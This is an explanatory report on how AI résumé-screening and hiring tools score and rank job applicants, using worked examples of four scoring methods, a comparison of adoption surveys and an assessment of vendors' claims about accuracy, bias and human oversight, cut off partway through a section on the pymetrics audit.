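# AI Hiring and Screening Tools: How They Score Candidates and What HR Staff Know About It

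## What do AI screening tools do, and who uses them?

An AI screening tool is software that scores, ranks, recommends or rejects job applicants before or while a person reviews them. Most employers buy these tools from outside companies, called vendors. The tools commonly run inside or alongside the employer's applicant tracking system, the database it uses to receive, store and move applications.

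Online job boards in the 1990s made it cheap to advertise a job and easy to apply for many. *Shaping the Future of Recruitment*, by Liu, Eaton and colleagues at Rutgers University, describes how employers adopted tracking software to handle the resulting applications and later added AI. Goldman Sachs received 315,126 applications for its 2024 internships, according to the World Economic Forum's *Hiring with AI doesn't have to be so inhumane* (2025). Stanford University's June 2026 news article *AI hiring tools show racial bias* reports that Google received more than 3 million applications in 2024 for about 20,000 roles.

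### One application, from submission to interview

Suppose someone applies for an analyst job at a large company. She fills in an online form and uploads a résumé, and the tracking system stores both. Software can reject her at this point using a knockout rule, a yes-or-no requirement that removes any applicant who doesn't meet it, regardless of the rest of the application. For example, the rule might require permission to work in the country or a professional licence.

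Other knockout rules are less obvious. *Hidden Workers* (Fuller, Raman and colleagues, 2021), a study by Harvard Business School and the consultancy Accenture, surveyed employers about the criteria their recruiting software applied. Among those whose software ranked or filtered candidates, 48% filtered out "middle-skills" candidates (roughly, people without a bachelor's degree) who had a gap of more than six months in their employment. Such a rule rejects candidates whether the gap came from a difficult pregnancy, a sick parent or a military spouse's relocation, and no recruiter sees the file.

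If an applicant gets past the knockout rules, the software turns her résumé into data. University of Colorado Boulder's *How school districts use applicant tracking systems to rank candidate resumes* describes the usual steps. The system extracts her education, jobs and certificates, compares them with keywords and criteria the employer has chosen, and produces a match score, which is a number or grade for that one job. The employer can give some criteria more weight than others. It can also set a cut-off score, below which the system rejects an applicant or moves the résumé to a separate folder. Some newer tools instead use a language model, an AI system trained on text, to read the résumé and write a score or a reason.

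Some employers add an online test before anyone reads the application. The best-documented case is the vendor pymetrics. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyzes its records from December 2018 to December 2022. Employers sent applicants to pymetrics to play 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. A model built for the specific job scored each applicant from 0 to 1 based on how they played, without using their résumé. A score above 0.5 meant "recommend", and a score below it meant "do not recommend".

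Other vendors sell AI systems that interview applicants. The World Economic Forum article describes one, made by micro1, that holds a spoken or written conversation with the applicant and adapts its questions to the job. In the trial that the article reports, only the top performers went on to a human interviewer.

After these stages, a recruiter opens a list of candidates, often with the highest scores at the top, and chooses whom to interview. Not every employer uses every stage, and the order varies.

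### Who sets the rules and who sees the score

The recruiter runs the search day to day and is the most likely to see the scores. The hiring manager will supervise whoever gets the job and should know what the work requires. The HR manager is responsible for the whole process, including the choice of tool. In a small firm, one person may do all three jobs.

The hiring manager and the people who run recruiting should work out the criteria together, but often they barely discuss them. In the survey by Fuller and colleagues, 72% of employers said that for a new middle-skills posting they reused the existing one or modified it slightly. Requirements accumulate as a result, and a filter may enforce a preference that nobody now at the company remembers choosing.

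An outside vendor often supplies the tool. The Society for Human Resource Management (SHRM), a US professional association, found in 2022 that 92% of organisations using automation or AI in HR got some or all of it directly from a vendor. If the tool relies on a language model, a different company may have trained that model, and it may know nothing about the job or the applicants.

Who sets the cut-off depends on the product. In the tracking systems that the Colorado page describes, the employer sets the minimum. Pymetrics used its own convention of 0.5, but its clients saw the results in two categories, three (red, yellow and green) or five. A recruiter who sees only a yellow label has much less detail than the underlying score would give. Bommasani and colleagues point out that employers shaped the outcome mainly at an earlier stage, by choosing at least 50 current employees in the role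 as examples of the people they wanted.

### Why a low rank can work as a rejection

Formally, pymetrics only made recommendations, and the employer decided whom to hire. But the average position in the data drew 2,404 applications, which would take one person 80 hours to read at two minutes each. The models recommended 58.2% of applicants per position on average, or roughly 1,400 people for a position of that size. A recruiter with ten interview slots could fill them all from the recommended group without looking at anyone marked "do not recommend".

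For this reason, Bommasani and colleagues treat "do not recommend" as equivalent to rejection. This is an assumption, because they had no record of what employers did next. It is reasonable, but less safe when a job attracts few applicants and a recruiter has time to read further down. Candidates low on a long ranked list are also effectively rejected, even without a cut-off, because a recruiter who stops at the 50th candidate never reaches the 900th.

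So a score can end an application without anyone deciding to reject the candidate, which makes the score's quality important. Reliability means that the same candidate gets the same score when nothing relevant has changed. Validity means that higher scores go to people who are better qualified or who do the job better. A reliable score may not be valid. For example, a tool that ranked people alphabetically would be consistent, but its rankings would be unrelated to how well they could do the job. Adverse impact is a substantially lower selection rate (the share of applicants whom the tool advances) for a protected group. In the US, it is often flagged when that group's rate is below 80% of the rate for the group selected most often.

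### Where the figure of 90 percent comes from

Stanford's 2026 article says that about 90 percent of employers "use AI to some extent in hiring". The paper it reports on, by Bommasani and colleagues, makes a narrower claim, that over 90 percent of US employers rely on algorithms to screen or rank applicants, and cites *Hidden Workers* as its source. The World Economic Forum article gives a third version, about "some form of automated system", without citing a source.

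Fuller and colleagues surveyed 2,275 senior leaders at companies with at least 50 employees in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany in January and February 2020. Of these employers, 63% had what the study calls a recruitment management system, software that supports recruiters and can score candidates automatically. The share was 75% in the US, 58% in the UK and 54% in Germany. More than 90% of employers used their system to initially filter or rank candidates (94% for middle-skills jobs and 92% for high-skills jobs).

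These figures are consistent only if the 90% refers to employers that had a system, since the others had no system to filter with. Multiplying the two shares shows that 58 to 59% of all the employers surveyed filtered candidates this way. For the US alone, the result would be around 70% if American firms used their systems at the same rate as the rest. That is a large majority of midsize and large companies, though less than 90%, and it includes simple filters on a degree or a work gap that many people would not call AI. The fieldwork took place more than two years before ChatGPT's release, so the figures don't measure the spread of language models in hiring.

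The study's wording made the confusion likely. Its executive summary refers to "more than 90% of employers in our survey" and elsewhere describes the systems as powered by AI. The trade site ITPro repeated the figure as a share of the employers surveyed in its article *Automated hiring systems are rejecting qualified candidates*.

The World Economic Forum article also gives no source for its claim that about 88% of companies use AI for initial screening. The figure is suspect because *Hidden Workers* reports the same percentage for something else, the share of employers who believed their process screened out qualified high-skills candidates for not matching the exact job description. The match may be a coincidence. *Hidden Workers* also cites a finding by the company Jobscan that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use an applicant tracking system, but a company can have such a system without using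 it to score candidates.

### What other surveys found

Other surveys put the share between a quarter and four fifths. SHRM surveyed HR professionals in 2022 and 2025, and also for *2024 Talent Trends* (2024) and *The State of AI in HR 2026*. Liu and colleagues surveyed 233 organisations in 2023. The highest recent figures come from three résumé companies: Resume.org, whose poll appears in HR Tech Feed's *1 in 3 Companies Anticipate AI Running Their Entire Hiring Process* (2025); Resume Genius, covered in Bramwell's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* (2026); and MyPerfectResume, covered in CPA Practice Advisor's *73% of Employers Say They Use AI in Hiring Decisions*.

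| Survey | When | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuller and colleagues | Jan–Feb 2020 | 2,275 senior leaders, firms with 50+ staff | Recruiting software that filters or ranks | 58–59% (calculated) |
| SHRM | Feb 2022 | 1,688 HR professionals | Automation or AI in any HR activity | Nearly 25% |
| Liu and colleagues | Mar–Jun 2023 | 233 organisations | Any of 31 listed hiring tools | 62% |
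| SHRM | Jan 2024 | 2,366 HR professionals | AI in any HR activity | About 25% |
| SHRM | Feb 2025 | 2,040 HR professionals | AI in any HR activity | 43% |
| HR Tech Feed | Aug 2025 | 1,399 workers who know their firm's hiring | AI to support hiring | 57% |
| SHRM | Dec 2025 | 1,908 HR professionals (1,722 in its methodology note) | AI in recruiting | 27% |
| Bramwell | Published Mar 2026 | 1,000 hiring managers | AI anywhere in hiring | 79% |
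| CPA Practice Advisor | 2026 | 1,000 hiring managers | AI in hiring decisions | 73% |

Much of the variation in these figures comes from company size. SHRM's 2022 respondents included many small employers. Only 16% of employers with fewer than 100 workers used automation or AI in HR, compared with 42% of those with 5,000 or more. Everyone in the Harvard sample worked at a firm with at least 50 employees.

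Differences in definition explain much of the rest. In 2022 SHRM asked about all HR activities, from hiring to performance reviews, and Maurer (2022), in *SHRM Research*, called the technology "more accurately intelligent automation". The trade publication HR Brew then misreported the result as one in four HR departments using AI or automation specifically in recruitment or hiring.

The Rutgers figure of 62% overstates how many organisations use AI to screen candidates. The 31 products on the survey's list included hiring software from LinkedIn, Workday and ADP, and an organisation could count as a user without ever scoring a candidate. Liu and colleagues asked about scoring separately. Among organisations with at least one tool, 46% never used AI to score or rank applicants, and 18% used it for this often or always. Across the whole sample, about a third ever used AI for scoring or ranking,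 and about one in nine did so regularly. These are probably the most useful numbers in any of the surveys because they measure screening itself, but they come from a small sample and date from 2023.

SHRM's 2025 survey reports that 43% of organisations use AI in HR and 51% use it for recruiting. The second figure can only be a share of the first group, so about 22% of all organisations use AI for recruiting. Of these, 66% had AI write job descriptions and 44% had it screen résumés, so roughly one organisation in ten uses AI to screen résumés.

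By December 2025, 27% of all organisations were using AI in recruiting, which SHRM says includes job postings and interview scheduling as well as screening. Over the same ten months, the share using AI anywhere in HR fell from 43% to 39%. Both samples were unweighted, so neither change is strong evidence of a trend. The largest organisations were still more likely than small ones to use AI in HR (60% versus 33%).

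The résumé companies asked different people. A hiring manager who pastes applications into a chatbot may well count that as company use, while an HR professional who is thinking of the department's software would not. This is a guess, but it would explain part of the difference. These companies also sell help to job seekers, who have more reason to pay if they think software will read their résumés. They also use "AI in hiring" broadly. Bramwell reports that the tools in the Resume Genius poll mainly supported administrative and early-stage tasks. The MyPerfectResume poll is harder to discount, since 65% of its hiring managers said that AI automatically rejects applicants before human review. According to the company's own account, *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut*, 51% of employers used AI to flag "risky" candidates, such as those with employment gaps.

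European figures are lower. The Sofia Globe's *Eurostat* (2025) cites Eurostat figures showing that 20% of EU enterprises with ten or more employees used AI for any purpose in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier. By Eurostat's definition, the share using AI in hiring cannot be higher than 20%. For the UK, the trade site Onrec cites a 2024 survey by the CIPD, the professional body for HR, in which 31% of organisations used AI or machine learning.

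The best current estimate seems to be that about a quarter of US employers use AI somewhere in recruiting, and that fewer use it to screen applicants. An applicant's chance of encountering a screening tool is probably higher than the share of employers using one, because large employers use these tools more and receive more applications. Bommasani and colleagues cite a figure that over 60% of the Fortune 100 were customers of the vendor HireVue in May 2023. The 4.2 million applications in their pymetrics data went to just 156 employers.

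## How does the software turn an application into a score?

Screening tools differ most in how they calculate the score. The four common methods are adding up points, comparing the résumé's wording with the job advertisement's, predicting from past hiring decisions, and asking a language model for an assessment.

To compare them, take the applicant for the analyst job again. Suppose the employer wants SQL (a language for querying databases), three years' experience as an analyst, Tableau (software for making charts) and an economics degree, in that order of importance. She has everything except Tableau, and she took a year off between two jobs.

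### Reading the résumé

Turning a résumé into data is called parsing. The fullest public description of a résumé-scoring product seems to be talentsconnect's *Instructions for Use*, which the German company wrote in April 2026 to comply with the EU's AI Act. In its tool, one program searches the text for skills on a standard list while a language model picks out skills and infers broader ones. For example, an applicant who lists SAP SuccessFactors, an HR program, also gets credit for knowing HR software in general.

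The company reports about 94% parsing accuracy on its own test CVs, but doesn't say how many CVs it used or what it counted as an error. If the figure applies to individual skills, the software would make about one mistake on a CV listing 20 skills.

Some failures have simple causes, such as the file format or the way a job title is written. Scanned documents give worse results than text files, and the tool described in Jobvite's *Talent Fit* can read a PDF only if it contains text rather than an image. Beamery, another vendor, warns that misspelled or shortened job titles such as "Snr IT Anlst" can produce poor matches.

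Products differ in what they show the recruiter when they can't assess a résumé. Greenhouse labels an unreadable résumé "Needs manual review". Workday's grading tool, HiredScore, gives no grade, according to Workday's *FAQ*. Workday's *Concept* (2023) says the company's separate skills-matching feature shows "Low" or "Unable to Score" when the file format is unsupported, the text isn't in English or there is too little information about skills. A recruiter who sees "Low" therefore can't tell whether the applicant lacks the skills or the software couldn't assess the résumé.

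### Applying knockout rules

Knockout rules usually rely on answers from the application form. The vendor Kula's *AI in application screening* describes a fixed order in which its software applies knockout rules, runs fraud detection if the employer has turned it on, and then produces the AI score. An applicant who fails a rule may therefore never get a score.

The employer writes the pre-screening rules. According to SAP's *How Pre-Screening Questions Feature Works in Recruiting Module*, an employer using SAP's recruiting software can mark a question as a "disqualifier", and anyone who answers it incorrectly is disqualified. Free-text questions can't be disqualifiers. In the system described in Cornerstone's *Pre-Screening Question Bank*, a failed applicant disappears from the recruiter's lists of new submissions and applicants but remains visible on the job's details page.

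These rules check the applicant's answers on the form, so a parsing error won't trigger them, but a misunderstood question or a wrong click can. Suppose this employer's only rule is that applicants must have permission to work in the country. The analyst applicant has it, so she goes on to scoring.

### Adding up points

With this method, the employer gives each requirement a weight, and the software adds up the weights of the requirements that the applicant meets. Suppose SQL is worth 40 points, experience 30, Tableau 20 and the degree 10. The applicant gets 40 + 30 + 0 + 10 = 80. If the parser can't read the dates of her jobs, the software has no evidence of three years' experience, and her score falls to 50.

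Some products give partial credit when a candidate falls short of a requirement. In an example from SAP's *Evaluating Job Seekers*, a candidate with four years' experience scores 80% on a five-year requirement, and one with six years scores 100% rather than 120%.

Workday's *Create Candidate Rating Template* (2024) shows how much a score depends on the employer's choices. In its worked example, an applicant's degree has a weight of 40 and her city a weight of 60. A bachelor's degree scores 80 out of 100 and Atlanta scores 100, so a graduate in Atlanta gets 32 + 60 = 92. Someone with a PhD (100) who lives in Dublin (80) would get 40 + 48 = 88. The example is only an illustration, but a real employer could use the same method to rank a candidate with a bachelor's degree above one with a PhD because of where they live.

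A percentage score can also leave out the most important requirements. Oracle's *Question and Competency Properties* gives an example in which Microsoft Word and Excel are required, while three other programs are optional "assets" with weights that add up to 100%. The required programs have no weight because they don't help distinguish between the remaining candidates. An applicant who knew Word and Excel but none of the optional programs would meet every requirement and score 0%.

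Point-based scores are the easiest kind to check. JobScore's *How are candidates matched to jobs?* tells recruiters to click on a score to see how the software calculated it, and advertises that the software uses no "hallucination-prone machine learning". Greenhouse uses AI to find skills in résumés but lets the hiring team choose the criteria and how much each one counts. The company recommends choosing only four to six key skills, because the score is spread across all of them. If a recruiter edits the criteria, the software re-scores everyone still at the application review stage.

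Many employers may never set the weights. Textkernel's *Most Common Mistakes*, written for companies that build its matching software into their own products, lists not setting them as the first mistake. The software then uses Textkernel's default weights. Its rules can also change the weights from job to job. For example, Textkernel's *Scoring* explains that the software ignores location for remote jobs.

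### Comparing the wording

The second method measures how similar the résumé is to the job advertisement. The software turns each text into a vector, which is a list of numbers. In the simplest version, each position in the list stands for one term, with a 1 if the term appears in the text and a 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose the terms are SQL, forecasting, Tableau and economics. The applicant's résumé mentions all of them except Tableau, so its vector is (1,1,0,1). The advertisement mentions all of them except forecasting, so its vector is (1,0,1,1). The usual measure is cosine similarity. To calculate it, multiply the two lists position by position, add the results, and divide by the product of the vectors' lengths. A vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which is √3 for both of these:

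(1×1 + 1×0 + 0×1 + 1×1) / (√3 × √3) = 2/3 ≈ 0.67

Two texts with exactly the same terms would score 1, and two with no terms in common would score 0. This calculation doesn't use the applicant's three years of experience. Workday's skills-matching feature also leaves out total years of work, how long someone used a skill and how recently they acquired it.

Her score of 0.67 matches the share of the advertisement's terms that she has, two of three, only because both texts contain three terms. An applicant with all three terms and five other skills would score 3 / (√3 × √8), or about 0.61, which is lower than hers even though he has everything the employer asked for. If the employer added the word "forecasting" to the advertisement, her score would rise to 0.87.

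Textkernel's *Querying* describes how the company's software calculates two scores to account for extra skills. One measures how well the candidate covers the job's requirements, and the other how well the job covers the candidate's skills. A developer with many more skills than the job needs scores high on the first and low on the second. A proprietary formula then combines them, so a customer can't work out how much the extra skills lower the combined score.

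Commercial tools mostly replace the ones and zeros with embeddings, which are vectors that a language model produces. An embedding can contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. Eightfold's *AI-powered talent matching* gives the example of "Pandas", a programming tool, whose vector is closer to the one for "Python" than to the one for "Panda".

Embeddings help applicants who describe their skills in different words from the employer's. They can also give credit for skills that are related but not equivalent. talentsconnect warns that its tool may match "Project Management" with "Change Management". In an Oracle example of matching existing staff to jobs, a worker who has analytical thinking but not the required data science gets 0.3 for data science and 1 for the other required skill, so her overall score is 0.65.

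Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, describe a complete version of this method in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*. A language model first rewrites each résumé and job description as a structured summary with fields such as role, skills and education. An embedding model turns the summaries into vectors, and the software ranks applicants by the cosine similarity between their vectors and the job's. They consider this process representative of the core of modern matching systems.

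ADP's *Profile Relevance FAQ's* (2026) describes a similar tool that compares experience, previous roles and skills with the job description, weights the three results, and labels the applicant an excellent, good, fair or low match. ADP names two of the models it uses but doesn't disclose the weights or the cutoffs between labels. Crosschq's *Resume Screen* states unusually clearly that such a score measures how similar the application is to the listed requirements.

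### Predicting from past decisions

The third method uses data on earlier applicants or current staff. The vendor trains a model on their characteristics and what happened to them to find the weights that best reproduce those outcomes. The model then applies these weights to new applicants.

A logistic model is a simple example. It adds up the weights to get a number z, and then converts z into a probability between 0 and 1:

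probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose the model starts everyone at −0.7, adds 0.8 for SQL, 0.6 for experience and 0.1 for the degree, and subtracts 0.3 for a year out of work. The applicant's z is 0.5, which gives a probability of 0.62. Without the gap, the probability would be 0.69. If recruiters often passed over people with gaps, the model can learn to do the same without anyone writing a rule against gaps.

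*Intelligent AI-Based Resume Screening and Ranking Framework* (Sabarirajan, Chandramowleeswaran and colleagues) describes a research prototype trained on shortlisted, hired and rejected applicants. A one-year gap in a résumé lowered the score by 0.28, almost as much as having Python, a required skill, raised it (0.31). The paper gives few details of its data, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Yashwant and colleagues recount that Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool learned to penalize résumés containing the word "women's".

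The meaning of 0.62 depends on the outcome that the model predicts. DataRobot's *Score Incoming Job Applicants*, a guide for companies that want to build their own model, gives the typical outcome as whether an applicant passes a recruiter's initial screen. Many organizations would rather predict job performance, it notes, but may have hired too few people into the role. If the model predicts the recruiter's screen and its probabilities are accurate, about 62 of every 100 applicants with this score would pass. (Pymetrics instead built its models from the game play of current employees.)

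Dayforce's HR software, which gives applicants letter grades, also learns from recruiters' decisions. According to Dayforce's *How Candidate Grades Are Determined* (2025), it treats candidates who move forward as positive examples and those the employer declines before an interview as negative ones. It typically starts learning for a job after 20 of each. Until then, parts of the grade may be missing, and an employer with no historical data gets grades based only on how closely applications match the job description.

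The weights depend on the data available when the software grades each applicant, so two people with the same qualifications who apply for the same job a few weeks apart could get different grades. According to Dayforce's *View Candidate Grades*, the employer can't change the factors in the model, but a recruiter who disagrees with a grade can replace it.

Eightfold's much larger model combines hundreds of features. It was trained on tens of millions of past pairings of candidates and jobs, using data on who applied, advanced, got hired and did well. One feature, "hireability", predicts what kind of company the candidate will join next and compares it with the employer. A well-qualified applicant could therefore lose points because people with her career history usually join other kinds of companies. Scoring her lower for this may save recruiters time, but it has little to do with whether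 she can do the job.

Employers can influence Eightfold's results by adding profiles of "ideal candidates". Recruiters see a score from 0 to 5 and can view explanations of it. In its public notice about the model, Eightfold (2025) says these explanations cover things such as skill, work and job-title relevance, but doesn't mention hireability. Neither account gives the weights.

### Asking a language model

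The fourth method is to give a language model the résumé, the job advertisement and a rubric, which describes what the employer wants and what each score means. The model then writes a score, usually with a reason. It generates this text piece by piece, choosing likely continuations, and it doesn't have to add anything up to produce a number. For the analyst applicant, it might write that her résumé shows strong SQL skills and relevant experience but no sign of Tableau, and give her 7 out of 10. It might give a different number if run again.

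Dweet's *Understanding Scores* explains the 1–10 scale of its tool Nova. An 8 means the résumé provides evidence for the main requirements, and a 7 means something important is still uncertain. Nova treats a skill the résumé doesn't mention as uncertain, not as a failure, so a 7 would be plausible for an applicant who never mentions Tableau. The scores are not percentages or counts of criteria met.

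Other products don't give a number. Employ's *Talent Fit AI Brief* describes a tool in the applicant tracking systems Lever, Jobvite and JazzHR that marks each applicant as a fit or not, without using a formula, and lists strengths, concerns and points to clarify. Employ tests its models' accuracy on its own dataset. It doesn't normally tell customers when it switches language models, so recruiters may see the same label at different times without knowing that different models produced it.

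In August 2026, Workday released an optional version of HiredScore in which a language model checks each qualification separately. According to Workday's *Wednesday, 5th August* (2026), applicants who meet all the basic qualifications get an A or B, and the rest get a C or D. Preferred qualifications and scores on the basic ones then separate A from B and C from D, but Workday doesn't explain how.

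The recruiter sees which requirements the applicant met, with an explanation and a pointer to the relevant part of the résumé. This makes a finding like "no Tableau" much easier to check than a single number. However, the model generates the explanation, which may not accurately describe how it reached its conclusion. Jobs opened before the employer's chosen switchover date keep the old algorithm, so for a while a company's recruiters may see A grades produced in two ways.

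The table shows how control is divided in one product of each type. Workday's *Steps* (2026) describes what recruiters see in the first.

| Product and method | Employer sets | Vendor sets | Recruiter sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workday rating template: points | Criteria, points for each answer, weights | How the software adds up the points | A rating with details, and a rank if the employer enables it |
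| ADP Profile Relevance: wording | The job description | Embedding models, weights, label boundaries | One of four labels, plus ratings for experience, role and skills |
| Dayforce grades: past decisions | The job description, what each candidate status means, whether to use historical data | The factors and the learning method | A letter grade and a report card |
| Employ Talent Fit: language model | The job description | The language model and its instructions | Fit or not, with reasons |

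### From a score to a grade or a rejection

Most tools simplify the score before showing it. The vendor talentsconnect is one of the few to publish the whole calculation. Its score is 75% similarity between the applicant's skills and the role, and 25% similarity between the documents as a whole. A related but differently named skill counts only if its similarity is at least 0.60, and its contribution is then reduced by 20%. A total of 65% or more is a "Strong Fit", 40–64% a "Good Fit", 20–39% a "Stretch", and anything lower "Aspirational".

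If both parts of the analyst applicant's score came to 67%, she would be labeled a "Strong Fit", the same as someone at 100%. She would still get that label at 65%, but not at 64%. If the hiring manager had marked Tableau as required, though, she could be no better than a "Good Fit", whatever her score.

Other products treat a missing requirement differently. Textkernel's software filters out candidates who lack a "must-have", so she wouldn't appear in the results. The new version of HiredScore would give her a C or D if Tableau were a basic qualification. Nova might still give her a 7 or 8, because its "must have" label doesn't cap the score. A recruiter who marks the same requirements as essential in two products could get very different shortlists.

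Employers using Kula's software set the cut-off score with a slider, and Kula's *Setting up AI screening criteria* uses 28 as an example. The software automatically rejects new applicants who score lower and records the reason as "Below AI score threshold". Automatic rejection is off by default, and Kula advises employers to review scores themselves for a while before turning it on. According to Kula's *Rejecting a candidate*, the threshold alone doesn't send an email, so rejected applicants aren't told unless the employer also sets up an email.

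Some cut-offs only affect labels. Tofarides explains in *Candidate Match Scoring* that users of the HR software CharlieHR choose the percentage that counts as a "fit match".

A cut-off may reflect the number of applicants rather than a standard of competence. DataRobot advises employers to compare how many good applicants they would wrongly reject, and how many weak ones they would wrongly accept, at different thresholds. It adds that they may need a lower threshold when few people apply, so an applicant rejected in a busy month could have passed in a quieter one.

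ADP's tool has no cut-off, and all applicants stay visible. But ADP reports "selection rates" of more than 80% for both men and women in a test on over 48,000 résumés. It must have counted certain ratings as selection to calculate these rates, but it doesn't state which ones.

A score's scale can be a choice about presentation. Affinda, which sells matching software, says its raw scores can be arbitrarily large, so it converts them into percentages to make them easier to understand. Another tool, SmartAssistant, switched from a 0–100 scale to five stars. INES's *New 5-Star Match Score* says the new scale has "less false precision" and avoids questions about why one candidate got 83 and another 82.

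A ranked list can make candidates look more different than their scores justify, because it places one above another even when their scores are almost equal. *Humble AI in the real-world* (Nair, Vejsbjerg and colleagues, 2025) examined pools of 1,000 candidates on a widely used hiring platform and found that most candidates were indistinguishable after allowing for uncertainty in the scores.

### What "67 percent" means

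A recruiter who sees "67% match" may be looking at the weighted share of requirements that an applicant meets, the similarity between two texts, the applicant's likeness to people who advanced in the past, or a number that a language model wrote. In that order, the four methods give the analyst applicant 80, 67, 62 and 70, counting the language model's 7 out of 10 as 70. The scores differ because the methods measure different things. If an employer used a cut-off of 65 with all four, she would pass three and fail the one based on past decisions. If the parser also missed her job dates, she would fail the one based on weighted requirements too.

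Even within one product, the same score can mean different things for different jobs. In *Calibration filters best practices*, a guide on Eightfold's community site, dkreiger (2024) warns that the highest score for some roles may be 3 out of 5. A recruiter who looked only at candidates scoring 4 or 5 would find nobody for those roles.

None of these scores is by itself the probability that someone will do the job well. The method based on past decisions comes closest because it can produce a probability, but this is usually the probability of passing a recruiter's screen or getting an interview. To predict performance, a vendor would need to know how earlier applicants did in the job, and employers know this only for the people they hired.

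The documentation doesn't always make clear what a score measures. Oracle's *Understand Top Candidate Suggestions* lists the fields its matching feature uses and says that candidates get 0 to 3 stars for profile, education, experience and skills. It calls the stars "relative indicators" and gives no formula. In a post on Oracle's customer forum, *Is it possible to know the evaluation criteria*, someone asks on behalf of a client for documentation explaining how the AI rating on candidate profiles is calculated.

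## What do vendors say about their tools, and what evidence do they give?

An HR team that can't find out how a tool scores candidates has to rely on what the vendor says. Vendors mostly claim that their tool is faster, more accurate and less biased than a recruiter, that it can explain its scores, and that a human still makes the decision. Each of these five claims needs different evidence, and vendors publish little of it.

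### Speed and accuracy

CloudApper, whose software ranks applicants inside other companies' tracking systems, advertises a "97% reduction in time spent" on shortlisting. It compares two minutes of software time with the two to four hours it says a recruiter needs to rank 50 candidates. It also uses the 97% figure for total time to hire, which is hard to believe. Rival vendor Cangrade puts the average time to hire at 41 days, and a 97% cut would leave about 30 hours for interviews, references and an offer.

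The time saved also depends on how long recruiters take without the software. Cangrade says in *How Resume Ranking Works* that recruiters spend an average of 7.4 seconds on each résumé. At that speed, 50 résumés take about six minutes, so software that takes two minutes would save only about four. The two vendors are probably describing different tasks, a first glance and a careful ranking.

Better evidence would compare the hours a named employer spent on hiring before and after adopting a tool, including time spent correcting it. HireVue's *2025 Global Guide to AI in Hiring* (2025) comes closer to this. It reports that the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia saved 6,743 hours a year by replacing phone screens with HireVue's assessments. That figure doesn't show whether the people hired were as good as before.

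Claims about accuracy are harder to interpret. Cangrade's *Resume Screening Software* compares eight screening approaches and puts the company's own product first, citing "up to 10× greater accuracy than traditional methods". The company originally used the figure for its pre-hire assessments, but also applies it to the résumé ranker it launched in May 2025.

Cangrade doesn't cite a study for its claim of a tenfold improvement in accuracy over traditional methods, or say what it means by "accuracy". If it means the share of correct decisions, the claim can be true only if traditional methods are right at most 10% of the time. If it means the correlation with job performance (where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect one), the correlation for traditional methods can't be above 0.1. Cangrade also stresses that the ranker has a US patent, but a patent isn't evidence that it picks better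 candidates. A validation study could provide that evidence by comparing the ranker's scores with how people later did in similar jobs. Cangrade itself advises buyers to ask vendors for validation data.

### Why hiding names doesn't remove bias

CloudApper says its AI is "blind to names, photos, ages". Cangrade lists "Bias Elimination" as a strength of its ranker because the software removes details such as names, gender and schools, but elsewhere it says that AI résumé screening "isn't inherently unbiased".

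If the software hides the name of the applicant for the analyst job, her résumé may still indicate her sex by mentioning a women's professional network. Her year out of work is a weaker clue, since women take more career breaks to look after children. Her graduation year and the date of her first job suggest her age, but the software can't ignore all her job dates without also losing evidence of the three years' experience that the employer wants. Her address may suggest her race if she lives in a segregated city.

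Details that correlate with race or sex, called proxies, can lower a candidate's score even if the software never works out the candidate's race or sex. CloudApper's own list of ranking factors includes job tenure, commuting distance and "cultural indicators", any of which could be a proxy.

Even results from computer games can contain information about a player's sex. In *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues examined data from the games that pymetrics used to assess applicants. The models didn't use players' sex as an input, but men's and women's results differed significantly on 19 of 64 measures according to one statistical test, and on 30 according to another.

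To support a claim of low bias, a vendor would need to publish each group's selection rate at the cut-off employers actually use, since a list of deleted data fields isn't enough evidence.

### Explanations and human decisions

CloudApper gives recruiters a note explaining each candidate's rank, with reasons such as "strong technical skills demonstrated in screening responses". An employer could check whether a note reflects what produced the rank by removing a certificate it mentions from the application and running the application again. If the rank stays the same, the certificate probably mattered less than the note implied.

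HireVue publishes an "AI Explainability Statement" and says its assessment algorithms are "static and deterministic", meaning they don't keep learning while in use and the same input always gives the same output. This commitment is more specific than most, and a customer could check it, but it doesn't show that the output is right.

Vendors also say that people stay in charge. In one guide, HireVue advises employers to tell candidates that "humans make final hiring decisions" and promises that automation will move candidates to the next step "without any manual effort". Both can be true if software picks the finalists and a person chooses among them. CloudApper calls its product a "decision support tool" and suggests that employers automatically schedule interviews for the highest-ranked applicants.

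The relevant evidence would be how often recruiters open low-ranked applications and how often they overrule the software. Cangrade advises buyers to look for "recruiter override rates", among other figures, but none of the three vendors gives an override rate with these claims.

### What vendors have published

The best count of vendors' evidence is more than seven years old. In *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2019), Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues narrowed a list of 322 recruiting companies to 18 that sold algorithmic assessments, mainly questionnaires, games and video interviews. They searched these companies' websites in April 2019, including white papers and webinars.

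Fifteen of the 18 vendors mentioned bias, but only seven discussed legal compliance or adverse impact in their own assessments. They published even less about validity. Thirteen provided no information on it, and two said they had validated their assessments but gave no details. The other three provided anything from a partial description to several studies. The researchers didn't ask for product demonstrations, so vendors may have had evidence that they didn't publish.

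Raghavan and colleagues suggest a legal reason why vendors concentrate on adverse impact. US guidelines require an employer to validate a selection method only if it has an adverse impact. If a vendor keeps the impact ratio (the lowest group's selection rate divided by the highest group's) above 0.8, the guidelines don't require its customers to prove that the tool picks better people.

Nobody seems to have repeated this count. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026) instead reviewed research and regulations in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*. They concluded that little independent evidence still supports vendors' claims about reducing bias and that independent audits are rare.

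### The audit of pymetrics

The best-documented exception is Wilson and colleagues' audit of pymetrics, conducted in summer 2020 and published in 2021. They tested the company's claim that it removes bias from each algorithm before using it, which it was still making in 2023 (pymetrics, 2023). The company tested each model on past players of its games, usually more than 10,000, with equal numbers from each racial group and sex. It rejected any model with an impact ratio below 0.8 (the 80% rule).

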